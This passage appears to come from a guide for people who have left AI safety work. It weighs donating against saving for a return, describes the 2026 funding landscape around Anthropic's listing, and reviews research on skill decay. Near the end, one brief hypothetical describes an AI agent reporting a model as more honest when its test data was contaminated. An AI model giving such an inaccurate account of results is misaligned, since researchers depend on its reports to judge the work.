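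If donors like the engineer stopped giving at the same rate, about 21% would stop each year. A ten-year plan would then produce an average of 4.25 years of donations, and its expected value would fall from 2 researcher-years to 0.85. This estimate may be too pessimistic for someone who chose a career partly to give. People in direct jobs also leave, so a fair comparison would reduce the expected value of both options.

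According to Giving What We Can, people who start with a temporary trial pledge and then take the full one keep their pledge much longer than average. The trial may help them form a habit, or it may filter out people who would have quit anyway. Either way, a trial is sensible for a trainee who has just left the field and doesn't yet know what their living costs will be.

### Saving for a return

Money given away can't fund a later return to AI safety. After his burnout, Alex began to save more, partly because he wouldn't have felt comfortable taking a pay cut of well over half without a large reserve. He would accept about £45,000 a year for a direct job if everything else about it were ideal, but he expects to need 125% to 250% of that in practice. Those figures depend on his existing savings, and someone with none would probably need more.

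Readers of *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, an essay urging people to start safety work without waiting for a job, disagree about whether to save or donate. One argues that saving to fund your own work is usually the most cost-effective donation, because money loses some of its value as it passes through funders and organisations. Another would much rather fund someone else now than themselves several years later. Safety work may be more valuable today, and a researcher who has already won a grant has passed a funder's evaluation, which the saver hasn't.

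The first reader replied that it depends on how much you believe in yourself compared with specific other people. Suppose the engineer can live on $50,000 a year. That money would also pay for four months of a researcher's time at an organisation, or ten months of an independent researcher's on Möhn's budget. Funding their own year is a good use of the money if they would get more done than the people they could otherwise support. That is uncertain for someone several employers have rejected, though rejections are weak evidence of ability.

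Another reader recommends having enough savings to last at least six months longer than you expect to need, and preferably a year longer. To attempt a one-year return, the engineer would then need $75,000 to $100,000, which would take two and a half to just over three years to save at $30,000 a year. Tax relief on donations makes saving somewhat more expensive than donating.

Alex prefers to donate now rather than wait because he thinks his yearly risk of losing interest in giving is higher than the return he could expect from shares after inflation. A donor-advised fund would lock the money in for charity, but he couldn't live on it while doing direct work. A trainee who seriously hopes to return to AI safety should therefore build up savings before promising a large share of their salary. Kaufman and Wise could afford to give 81% in 2025 because they had substantial savings and had paid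 off two-thirds of their house.

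## How much is an individual's donation worth to AI safety in 2026?

The value of one more donated dollar depends on what the large donors already fund and what they will fund next, because a donation may only replace money that another funder would have given.

A donation's value also depends on how much money there is in total, because funders tend to support the best projects first. A common rule of thumb is that when funding doubles, the next dollar does half as much good. A Coefficient Giving employee, writing in a personal capacity in February 2026, used roughly this rule to predict that earning to give would become less valuable over the next few years.

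### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A rough forum estimate puts all donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at $1.6 billion, with $1.2 billion of it from Coefficient Giving.

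Coefficient Giving has said that this concentration is a problem. In October 2025 it called for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient Giving also advises other donors and invites people who give over $250,000 a year to join its own funds. Donors who join add money, but the same staff still choose the projects, so this does little to correct the blind spots.

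Other grantmakers are much smaller. Transformer names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, which all help wealthy people give to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which outside recommenders assess applicants.

The next large source of funding is likely to be people who became rich by building AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers donations to all causes, not only AI safety. Anthropic has now gone public, and OpenAI may follow next year.

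### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's staff got their first large chance to sell shares in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic opened a tender offer, an organised sale of shares in a private company, which let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. A donation adviser, relying partly on private information, wrote that staff sold about $5 billion for themselves and another $250 million through donor-advised funds. They would have sold more for charity, but the rules capped the amount.

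The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that it had priced its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Three pools of charitable money now depend on the share price.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | How firm is it? | When could it pay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | The company has already contributed the shares | No timetable |
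| Staff pledges and the company's matching gifts | About $66 billion | An outside estimate of what staff have pledged, plus the match | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $112 billion | Not legally binding | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The fund is the least likely of the three to pay for outside safety research. Anthropic says it keeps its own safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

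Staff pledges look more promising for AI safety. About half of staff take part in the donation programme, and Anthropic matches the shares they pledge three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. But most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about mid-May 2027. The money may then stay in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying it out.

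The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain pool. Anthropic describes it in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

All of this was worth somewhat less a few days after the listing. AI shares were already falling, and Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes investors' doubts about whether AI spending will pay off soon enough. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The founders' pledge lost about $20 billion in value over those three trading days. It had regained about $13 billion by 4 December, when the shares were back at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight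 Trading* (2026).

So far, the autumn drop in the share price has made the size of future gifts harder to predict but has not put the gifts themselves at risk. Transformer valued the founders' pledge at about $38 billion in March. The shares would have to fall roughly two-thirds below their listing price for the pledge to return to that value.

Very little of the money has reached safety organisations yet. Canelakes lists what Anthropic itself has given or promised: $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is close to AI safety, and it is political spending. Individual employees have probably given to safety organisations, but nobody has published a total.

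### The argument for giving early

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, the engineer who left Google for pandemic detection, argued that donors who share the outlook of Anthropic's staff should give sooner. He imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give half in each year or all of it now. Compared with splitting the money, giving it all now would raise the charity's funding this year by 9% and lower it next year by only 1%.

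Kaufman argues that a charity that suddenly receives ten times its usual income can't spend it well, because hiring and training take time, so each extra dollar does less good. Money that arrives a year earlier can pay for the managers and systems the charity needs to use a larger budget well. He had seen this in his own work, and he also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

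The argument doesn't require much confidence that the money will come. Suppose a donor can give $1 now or invest it and give $1.07 in a year. If funding has by then grown to *k* times its present level with probability *p*, and otherwise stayed the same, the rule of thumb above puts the expected value of waiting, compared with giving now, at

1.07 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

This falls below 1 when *p* is above about 7% for a tenfold increase, or about 13% for a doubling. Most people who have followed Anthropic's listing would put the chance of AI safety funding doubling far above 13%.

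The argument for giving early is weakest where it assumes that other donors will not adjust. One reply to Kaufman pointed out that a large funder should move spending from years when money does little to years when it does more. If Coefficient Giving expects far more donations in 2027, it can spend more in 2026, which reduces the advantage of giving early for everyone else. It may already be doing so. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends".

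But a big funder can't do this perfectly, because it has limited staff to assess applications and will never support some organisations. Kaufman's argument is therefore strongest for projects that Coefficient Giving has missed or avoided and that Anthropic's staff are likely to fund later.

### Doubts about how much will arrive

Commenters on Kaufman's post gave very different estimates of the total. One, who admitted to making up the numbers, supposed that employees owned at most $50 billion of shares, $20 billion of it held by people sympathetic to effective altruism. If three-quarters of these people kept their word and gave away half, they would donate $7.5 billion. Another commenter replied that almost nobody gives half. From memory, they said that people who say they are earning to give typically donate about 5% of their income, and they guessed a total of $250 million to $1 billion,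 mostly in the first few years.

Later events support the higher estimate, at least for pledges. The company is worth four or five times what it was when they wrote, and Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares before any match. If the adviser's account of the tender offer is right, $250 million was already in donor-advised funds by the spring, which equals the bottom of the lower range.

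However, staff have not necessarily donated the shares they pledged. The adviser wrote in March that about 99% of those shares had not moved into donor-advised funds. One commenter thought they already had, and that the pledges were therefore binding. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Employees who believe that AI will transform the world within a few years have a reason to give soon, but they also have demanding jobs.

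Some charities are cautious because of FTX. When Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in 2022, organisations lost grants they had been promised, and some had to return money they had received. A crash across the whole industry would shrink later gifts, but Kaufman thinks charities wouldn't have to return earlier ones, because nobody could reclaim donations of honestly earned shares.

The donors may also have other priorities, and much of the money could go to global health, animal welfare or local charities. But if even a tenth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $1.1 billion a year, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's estimated spending on safety in 2026. That makes a long-run shortage of money across the whole field unlikely, unless AI shares collapse. The $1.6 billion estimate comes from a writer who expects far more money than safety nonprofits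 could ever need, but who still thinks that donors are spending too little now and that good projects are going unfunded.

### What the large donors leave unfunded

Some organisations refuse the new money because they assess the companies it comes from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it is usually stricter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also turns down personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A former trainee who becomes an engineer at a bank can give to either organisation, but Tarbell would turn down a donation from one who joins OpenAI.

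An organisation with a refusal policy will benefit less from Anthropic's listing, so an outside donor's gift to it should keep more of its value after 2027. The organisation isn't necessarily short of money, since Coefficient Giving and other foundations may cover its costs. Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.

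PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want to stop or slow AI development, are unlikely to get much money from sales of Anthropic shares, according to Transformer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Whether or not that is fair, people who made their money at an AI company have a reason to prefer safety research that the company can use.

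These groups may be the best use of money in the field for a donor who thinks a pause is the best policy, but a donor who thinks a pause would backfire has no reason to support them just because they are short of money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, tells readers not to fund organisations whose approach they think is ineffective, whatever other people think.

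Small early projects are easier for most donors to agree on. A funder that distributes hundreds of millions of dollars can't spend weeks on a $20,000 request, and it may take months to answer. The $25,000 that Manifund's regrantors gave Joseph Bloom in 2023 is an example of what a quick decision can do. New donors from Anthropic could eventually fill this gap too, but many of them will have large sums to give and little time, which favours established organisations.

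Political giving is the only area where the law limits rich donors. In the 2025–26 election cycle, a US citizen or permanent resident could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately, so an engineer could give a candidate as much as a billionaire could. By March, Anthropic employees had given a total of $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI regulation, according to Transformer.

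The cap applies only to direct contributions to candidates. Outside groups can raise unlimited amounts, so small donors to them are again competing with very large ones. Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action, for example, is a hundred times what its employees had given those four campaigns.

*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that advocacy groups are badly underfunded compared with research nonprofits and that donors should switch, even if they lose a tax deduction. In the US, charities that qualify for the deduction can do only limited lobbying. For someone who pays 35% tax on their last dollar of income, a deductible gift of $50,000 costs about $32,500. An advocacy group would get $32,500 for the same cost, so each dollar it receives has to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the gift to charity. That is plausible before a close vote on an AI bill and less so in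 a quiet year. Anthropic's match applies only to gifts to charities, which gives its staff another reason to leave funding advocacy to other donors.

### The same gift to two organisations

Suppose a trader wants to give $50,000 a year to AI safety research and is choosing between two organisations. The first resembles Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Say the grant lasts three years. The second has four researchers who cost $150,000 each. It has raised $550,000 of the $600,000 it needs and will cut a post if it can't raise the rest. Apart from the $36 million, these numbers are invented.

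| | Well-funded organisation | Organisation about to cut a post |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $12 million | $600,000 |
| Gift as a share of the budget | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| What happens without the gift | The same staff do the same work | One researcher leaves |
| Likely effect of the gift | The main funder gives $50,000 less next time | The researcher stays |
| Researcher-years added | About 0.1 | 0.33 to 1 |

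The gift to the first organisation frees $50,000 for Coefficient Giving to spend elsewhere, enough to fund a third of a researcher-year. If Coefficient Giving's least valuable grants do 30% as much good as an average research post, the trader has added 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.1 researcher-years. If the money only adds to the organisation's reserves, the effect is close to zero for now.

At the second organisation, the gift usually adds less than a whole researcher-year. If the organisation cut the post, it could spend the remaining $100,000 on something else. If it would have spent this money equally well, the gift adds only the third of a researcher-year that it paid for. The gift adds a full year if the $100,000 would otherwise have been lost, for example because another donor had promised it only for that post.

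On these assumptions, the second gift does three to ten times as much good. The advantage would disappear if the researcher at the small organisation were less than 30% as productive as a researcher at the large one, which is possible. Other funders may have turned the small organisation down for good reasons. The trader should ask who has refused to fund it and why, how many months of reserves it has, and which post it would cut. An organisation that names the person and the date is more convincing than one that says it could always use more money.

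The comparison may also change within a year. If the small organisation accepts money from Anthropic's staff, it may have no funding gap by late 2027. The trader should then give a few months' notice and look for another recipient.

### Donating now or saving for a return

For someone who doesn't expect to return to AI safety work, this favours giving soon. A trader with a secure job could bring forward a year or two of donations to before May 2027, when Anthropic's staff should be able to give much more freely. The donations should go to organisations with a funding gap they can describe, since giving early has little advantage at organisations that Coefficient Giving already funds well.

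A person who hopes to return has a harder choice. Take an engineer who can give or save $30,000 this year and could live on $50,000. As a donation, the money would add 0.2 researcher-years at an organisation that really needs it. As savings, it would cover 0.6 years of the engineer's own work. If the engineer never returns, the money can still go to charity, but suppose that new donors have by then halved its value to 0.1 researcher-years. With a probability *q* of returning, saving is better when

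0.6*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.2,

which means when *q* is above 20%. This assumes that the engineer would be as productive as the researcher they could have funded. If they would be only half as productive, the chance of returning has to be above 50%.

Anthropic's money could also help the engineer by funding new grants and posts, which would make it cheaper to return to AI safety. But relying on it is risky. If AI shares collapse, safety funders will have less to give, software companies may cut jobs, and any shares the engineer owns in their employer may lose value at the same time. Stan makes a similar point about nonprofits that scrutinise AI companies, since the nonprofits' income increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Savings meant to fund a return to AI safety are therefore safer in cash or government bonds than in AI shares.

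A crash would also leave fewer donors competing to fund good projects, so the engineer's savings would do more good if donated then than now. This is another reason for someone with less than a year's living costs in the bank to save first. Someone who already has that much can donate anything beyond it this winter.

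## Do skills stay current enough for a return?

An engineer who saves money for a return to AI safety assumes that someone will still want to hire them. That assumption is reasonable for people who spend two or three years writing software or building machine-learning systems, but riskier for people whose jobs use little of what they learned. Knowledge of current research goes out of date in almost any outside job.

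Skills lose value when people forget them or when the field moves on and makes them obsolete. A former fellow might forget how to prove a theorem, or remember how to use a software library that everyone else has abandoned. Practice prevents forgetting, but it doesn't help with skills the field no longer uses.

### Which jobs maintain which skills

The table covers five things a trainee may want to keep. Nobody has measured how fast safety trainees lose any of them, so the ratings are judgements that draw on research about other workers. In the table, "machine-learning practice" means training models, running experiments on them and finding out why they go wrong.

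| Asset | Risk of forgetting | Risk of obsolescence | Outside jobs that maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | High if learned quickly, low after years of use | Very low | Quantitative research, some academic posts |
| Software engineering | Low after several years' practice | Moderate, because tools change faster than principles | Software engineering, some data science and finance jobs |
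| Machine-learning practice | High after a short course | High | Machine-learning engineering, some quantitative research |
| Knowledge of current research | Moderate | Very high | Very few |
| Professional contacts | Moderate, as former colleagues forget the details of someone's work | Moderate, as they change jobs | None reliably |

Jobs with similar titles can differ in which skills they keep current. A quantitative researcher who tests statistical models every day keeps up their mathematics and some machine-learning practice, while a trader at the same firm may use little beyond probability and mental arithmetic. A web developer gets better at software engineering but may not train a model for years. The size of the employer can matter too. Young workers in Germany gain skills faster at large firms than at small ones, which is a reason to consider a large firm, even though burnout seems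 to be less common at small ones.

### How much people forget

Laboratory studies give some of the most worrying figures. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. People tested straight after training had lost almost nothing, but after more than a year the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that gap would do worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to retain mathematics or programming.

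But 88% of these results came from laboratories, and the review left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task. Someone who moves from safety research to software engineering keeps using part of what they learned every day, so they should lose much less.

Training for real jobs seems to last better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. For gaps of more than a day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much more a trainee would lose in three years away than in one.

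A larger and more recent review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. The review includes only skills with a physical component, so these numbers are a poor guide to programming or research. It also warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. For someone returning to a job, relearning matters at least as much as retention, because losing a skill does little harm if two weeks of practice restores it.

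How thoroughly people learn something greatly affects how well they retain it. Arthur and colleagues describe overlearning, practice beyond the point of first getting a task right, as apparently the most important influence on retention. The psychologist Harry Bahrick gave algebra tests to more than 1,000 people, some of whom had taken the course 74 years earlier. AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an article from an American teachers' union, concludes from his work that people will probably never forget material they reviewed consistently over several years, even if they never use it again.

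Knowledge from school and university typically fades for one to six years, then stays stable for decades. A trainee can therefore expect to keep most of their linear algebra through several years at a bank if they learned it in a mathematics degree, but not if they learned it in a month to get through a machine-learning course.

The best evidence from an actual occupation comes from Greece, where education graduates used to be entitled to a state teaching post but often waited years for one. They joined a national list in order of the exact date of their degree, which could depend on when a lecturer entered their last grade. Two equally good teachers who graduated in the same month could therefore wait for different lengths of time.

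Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2022), in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, used this accident to measure how waiting affected teachers' work. Each extra year a teacher spent without formal employment lowered their students' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. The economists estimated that teachers' skills depreciated by 4.3% a year and that a year of experience added 6.8%.

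In their model, a working teacher improves by 6.8 − 4.3 = 2.5% a year, while a waiting teacher gets 4.3% worse each year. After three years, the working teacher's skill is 1.025³ = 1.08 times its original level, and the waiting teacher's is 0.957³ = 0.88 times. The teacher who waited is then 12% worse than at graduation and 19% worse than the colleague who got a post immediately.

These teachers resemble safety trainees in some ways. Nearly all were early in their careers, and many did other work while they waited. *Human Capital Depreciation* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports a survey of 200 current and former teachers, of whom 54% had given private lessons and 39% had worked outside education, for example as waiters.

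But the teachers could not take full-time formal jobs without losing their place on the list, and their pay and next post did not depend on how well they taught. A software engineer who uses much of their training at work and wants to impress a future employer should forget less than the teachers did. However, school subjects change slowly, so very little of the 4.3% comes from skills going out of date.

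General abilities seem to hold up during a break from work. In *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2025) followed unemployed workers in Germany and found no decline in a wide range of cognitive and other skills. They found the same pattern in the United States. This is compatible with the Greek result, since a person can keep their general abilities while getting worse at a specific task, such as teaching calculus. However, the longer the German workers were unemployed, the less likely they were to find a job and the less they earned when they found one. Employers may hold a long absence against people even when their abilities haven't changed. Someone who has had a good job in another field probably faces less suspicion than someone who hasn't worked.

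Research on people who change fields while staying in work would be more relevant, but there is little of it. Dinerstein and colleagues cite one economic model that estimates a 31% loss for white-collar workers who change industries, and another that estimates depreciation of 6 to 8%. They caution that such estimates are hard to compare because each model defines depreciation differently. Also, the 31% estimate is for people entering a new industry, while a returner goes back to one they already know.

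### How quickly skills become obsolete

Job adverts give some idea of how fast employers' requirements change. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared 22.7 million online adverts from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill obsolete if it was common in 2007 but absent or at least five times rarer in 2019, and new if it was common in 2019 but absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007.

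In 2019, 47% of computing and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill, compared with under 20% of jobs in education and law. About 16% of computing and mathematical job adverts from 2007 asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once a standard tool for animated websites.

About 41% of job adverts in computing, mathematics, engineering and architecture required a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for beginners to 24% for people with four years or more. So someone returning to a technical field has a lot to catch up on, but the people who stayed have had to learn much of the same material.

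Deming and Noray describe this with a simple model in which a worker's earnings in year *t* are proportional to

(*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1).

*H* is what the worker knew at the start, *a* is what they learn each year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose a safety researcher starts with *H* = 100, learns 10 a year and works in a field where 8% of tasks are new each year. After five years, their skills are worth 150 × 0.92⁵ = 99, about the same as at the start. A colleague who left and learned nothing relevant has 100 × 0.92⁵ = 66. If the colleague's outside job taught them half as much as safety research would have, they have 82, about halfway between the two.

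The rates in this example are invented, and Deming and Noray use the model to explain earnings, not to predict who can return. Their earnings data fit the model. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers but only 33% more by age 50.

Obsolescence did less harm to people who kept programming. Deming and Noray cite a study of what happened after Apple said it would no longer support Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but programmers quickly learned other tools, so their wages didn't suffer. An engineer in a technical job can expect to learn new tools as part of the work, while a management consultant would have to learn them in their own time.

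The adverts are less informative about AI safety. They record what employers asked for rather than what workers could do, and about a third of the changes concerned specific software. The data also end before large language models became widespread. The share of science and technology adverts that mentioned machine learning or AI rose from 3.9% in 2007 to 20.4% in 2019, and the tools have changed much faster since. A trainee who leaves in 2026 can expect more of their skills to be out of date after three years than these figures imply.

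### What people who left have said

There is very little direct evidence about former safety trainees. When Möhn left in 2020, the only loss that worried him was forgetting machine learning for the third time. The timeline in *I'm leaving AI alignment* shows that he had just studied the basics for the third time. He had learned the subject in separate bursts and used it little in between, and people tend to forget what they learn this way.

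His research has also aged. His last project adapted code for iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems by building up from tasks that people can check. He stopped a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3. Someone who left then and returned now would recognise the underlying problem of how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, but would have to learn almost all the current tools from scratch.

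The Canadian developer who retrained in policy felt out of date within a year, before taking any other work. This suggests that free time alone doesn't keep people current.

Both accounts are self-assessments, and Möhn's is a prediction. People who have left the field can't easily tell how rusty they are until they try the work again, and nobody has tested former trainees after a gap.

### When outside experience helps

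A more optimistic commenter on Möhn's essay suspected that, for most people, working elsewhere as a machine-learning engineer for one or two years before joining a safety team, rather than joining straight from university, would make very little difference to their overall impact. The commenter said this would depend on what the person already knew, how fast they learned and how much supervision they needed, and that the engineering route might not suit people who only wanted to do theory. Möhn agreed that the route would have been sensible and couldn't remember why he had dismissed it.

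That argument applies to machine-learning engineering but probably doesn't apply to trading or web development. It was also made before junior hiring fell, so a new graduate may now struggle to get the outside job.

Employers have since given it some support. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They described two kinds of technical safety job at frontier AI companies. Researchers test new ideas, while people in implementation roles build those ideas into products. An implementer might have to make a model produce less harmful output without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

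Implementation requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. A former trainee with five years at a large software company may therefore be a better candidate than someone who spent those years moving between short research posts. But AI companies fill many of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know their systems. Joining such a company as an ordinary engineer and transferring later may be the surest way in, though some trainees would refuse because they think its products are dangerous.

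The interviewees also wanted people who could find their way around large production codebases and coordinate with other teams. An engineer at a bank may do both every week, while a fellow on a three-month research project gets little practice at either. The interviewees found research taste the hardest ability to find. This is the judgement to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and drop what isn't working. Ordinary software jobs give little practice at choosing research questions. Quantitative research gives more, but someone who can judge which price patterns are real may still not know which safety problems matter.

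In policy work, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how officials make policy, and much of this is hard to learn by reading. A policy trainee who takes a civil service job in transport or health would gain the experience that the Canadian developer lacked. They would fall behind on AI papers, but those are easier to catch up on.

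MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, few of which concerned policy. The interviewees described what they look for in general and were not assessing people who had left and come back. Still, several of the skills they found scarce are ones people learn in other industries, so leaving doesn't have to make someone less employable.

### What AI tools change

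AI coding tools have reduced the value of some skills that a trainee might worry about losing. One example is Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that since early 2024 candidates have had to speed up code for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and dozens of them now work at the company.

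Anthropic has had to revise its hiring test three times because its model, Claude, kept getting better at it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*. Earlier versions of Claude outperformed more than half of the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. The replacement test has unusual constraints inspired by programming puzzles. Newer models are much stronger than Opus 4.5, so this version may soon need replacing too.

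A test like this puts returners at less of a disadvantage than one that rewards familiarity with the latest tools, because its constraints are new to everyone. But it is only one company's test for one kind of engineer, and someone who hasn't written fast code for five years would still be at a disadvantage.

The skills that have lost the most value are remembering syntax, writing routine code and quickly running standard experiments to someone else's plan. Judgement has become more valuable. MATS Research's interviewees found that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is poorly designed and can correct it, while juniors often accept it and build something a colleague later has to rewrite. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Safety organisations' 2026 job adverts include few junior roles, which is consistent with that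 expectation.

Most technical organisations in the interviews also expected that, within two years, they would value people who create new lines of research more than they did then. At the time they mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on existing ones. A reader who asked how well a similar 2024 report had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked, so such a forecast is a weak basis for a trainee planning a five-year absence.

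Returners can almost certainly catch up faster than they could in 2020. They can use a language model to explain an unfamiliar paper, suggest what to read next and set up an experiment that would once have taken a week of solving software problems. Someone who has forgotten a library's commands hardly needs to relearn them. But the people who stayed have the same tools and more practice at using them for research, so a returner can quickly get back to the standard expected when they left and still be behind current researchers.

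A returner also has to know when an AI tool is wrong. Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method makes a model more honest, but some of the test questions were also in the training data. A careful data scientist would think to check for this, even after three years in another field, but might not know that safety researchers had found a flaw in the honesty test itself. People in outside jobs keep their general habits of checking evidence better than their knowledge of a field's particular mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured how long returners take to catch up when they use AI.

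### Ways of staying current

Trainees with full-time jobs have limited spare time, so it helps to compare how long different activities take. The hours below are rough estimates and will vary with experience.

| Activity | Cost | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers and summaries | 2 hours a week, or 100 a year | Following the field and deciding when to return | Gives an employer nothing to assess |
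| Replicating a published result | 20 to 60 hours | Machine-learning practice | Rarely leads to new contacts |
| Part-time project with a safety researcher | 8 hours a week for three months, or about 100 | Research judgement, contacts and a recent reference | Hard to get and hard to combine with long hours |
| Short course | About 30 hours part-time, or 160 for four weeks full-time | Relearning the basics before a return | Goes out of date if taken too early |

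The project is usually the best use of 100 hours. MATS Research found that employers gave more weight to references from people who had worked directly with a candidate than to qualifications, interviews or publications. A researcher who worked with the candidate last spring can also vouch for their current ability, which a mentor from three years ago can't do. People who can't get a project can publish a replication with its code, which at least gives an employer something to examine.

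Reading is easy to overdo. Two hours a week for three years comes to about 300 hours, and much of what a person reads in the first year will be out of date by the third. Skimming summaries for most of that time and reading seriously in the last few months would be more efficient. Regular reading does help people stay interested and notice when a suitable job appears, which may matter more than the knowledge they gain.

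Mathematics is different because it doesn't go out of date. The Learning Scientists' *Spaced Retrieval Practice Benefits Long-Term Learning and Transfer* describes an experiment with engineering students on a precalculus course. Students who practised recalling the material at spaced intervals learned more than those who practised in a block, and they still had an advantage in calculus the next semester. The experiment lasted months, not years, but it suggests that a trader would retain more linear algebra by doing an hour of problems every fortnight than by cramming for 25 hours once a year.

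Contacts take less time to maintain than skills. MATS Research recommends that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A fellow about to leave the field should ask for one right away, while the mentor remembers the details. Organising programmes also lets people stay in touch without having to follow the research. A few months after he left, Möhn coordinated the application process for an AI Safety Camp, even though he disliked keeping up with new papers.

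Some organisations told MATS Research that they would like to assess candidates through four-week work trials. A trial would suit returners with old references, because they could show what they can do now. But it would be hard to fit around a job, so they might need unpaid leave and savings.

A software engineer who hopes to return in three years could skim summaries for half an hour a week (75 hours), replicate one paper in the second year (40 hours) and do a part-time project in the third (100 hours). This takes 215 hours in total, less than reading for two hours a week throughout, and produces a piece of work and a reference. Someone who left because of burnout could sensibly skip the first year of this, because they can relearn most of what they would forget. A trader with little free time could leave most of the catching up until they resign and, if their contract allows it, take a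 full-time course during garden leave.

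## Who has come back, and what made it possible?

A former trainee who wants to return in 2026 can apply for far more jobs than one who tried in 2022, but published accounts describe hardly anyone who left AI safety for an unrelated career and then came back. The clearest case is a software engineer who gave up on alignment around 2005, took it up again in 2017, and does the work unpaid. Most of the other people known to have moved either changed employers within the field or entered it for the first time from finance.

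### Where hiring has grown

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. Technical work grew from 300 to 600 and policy and support work from 100 to 500, so more than half of the new posts were outside technical research.

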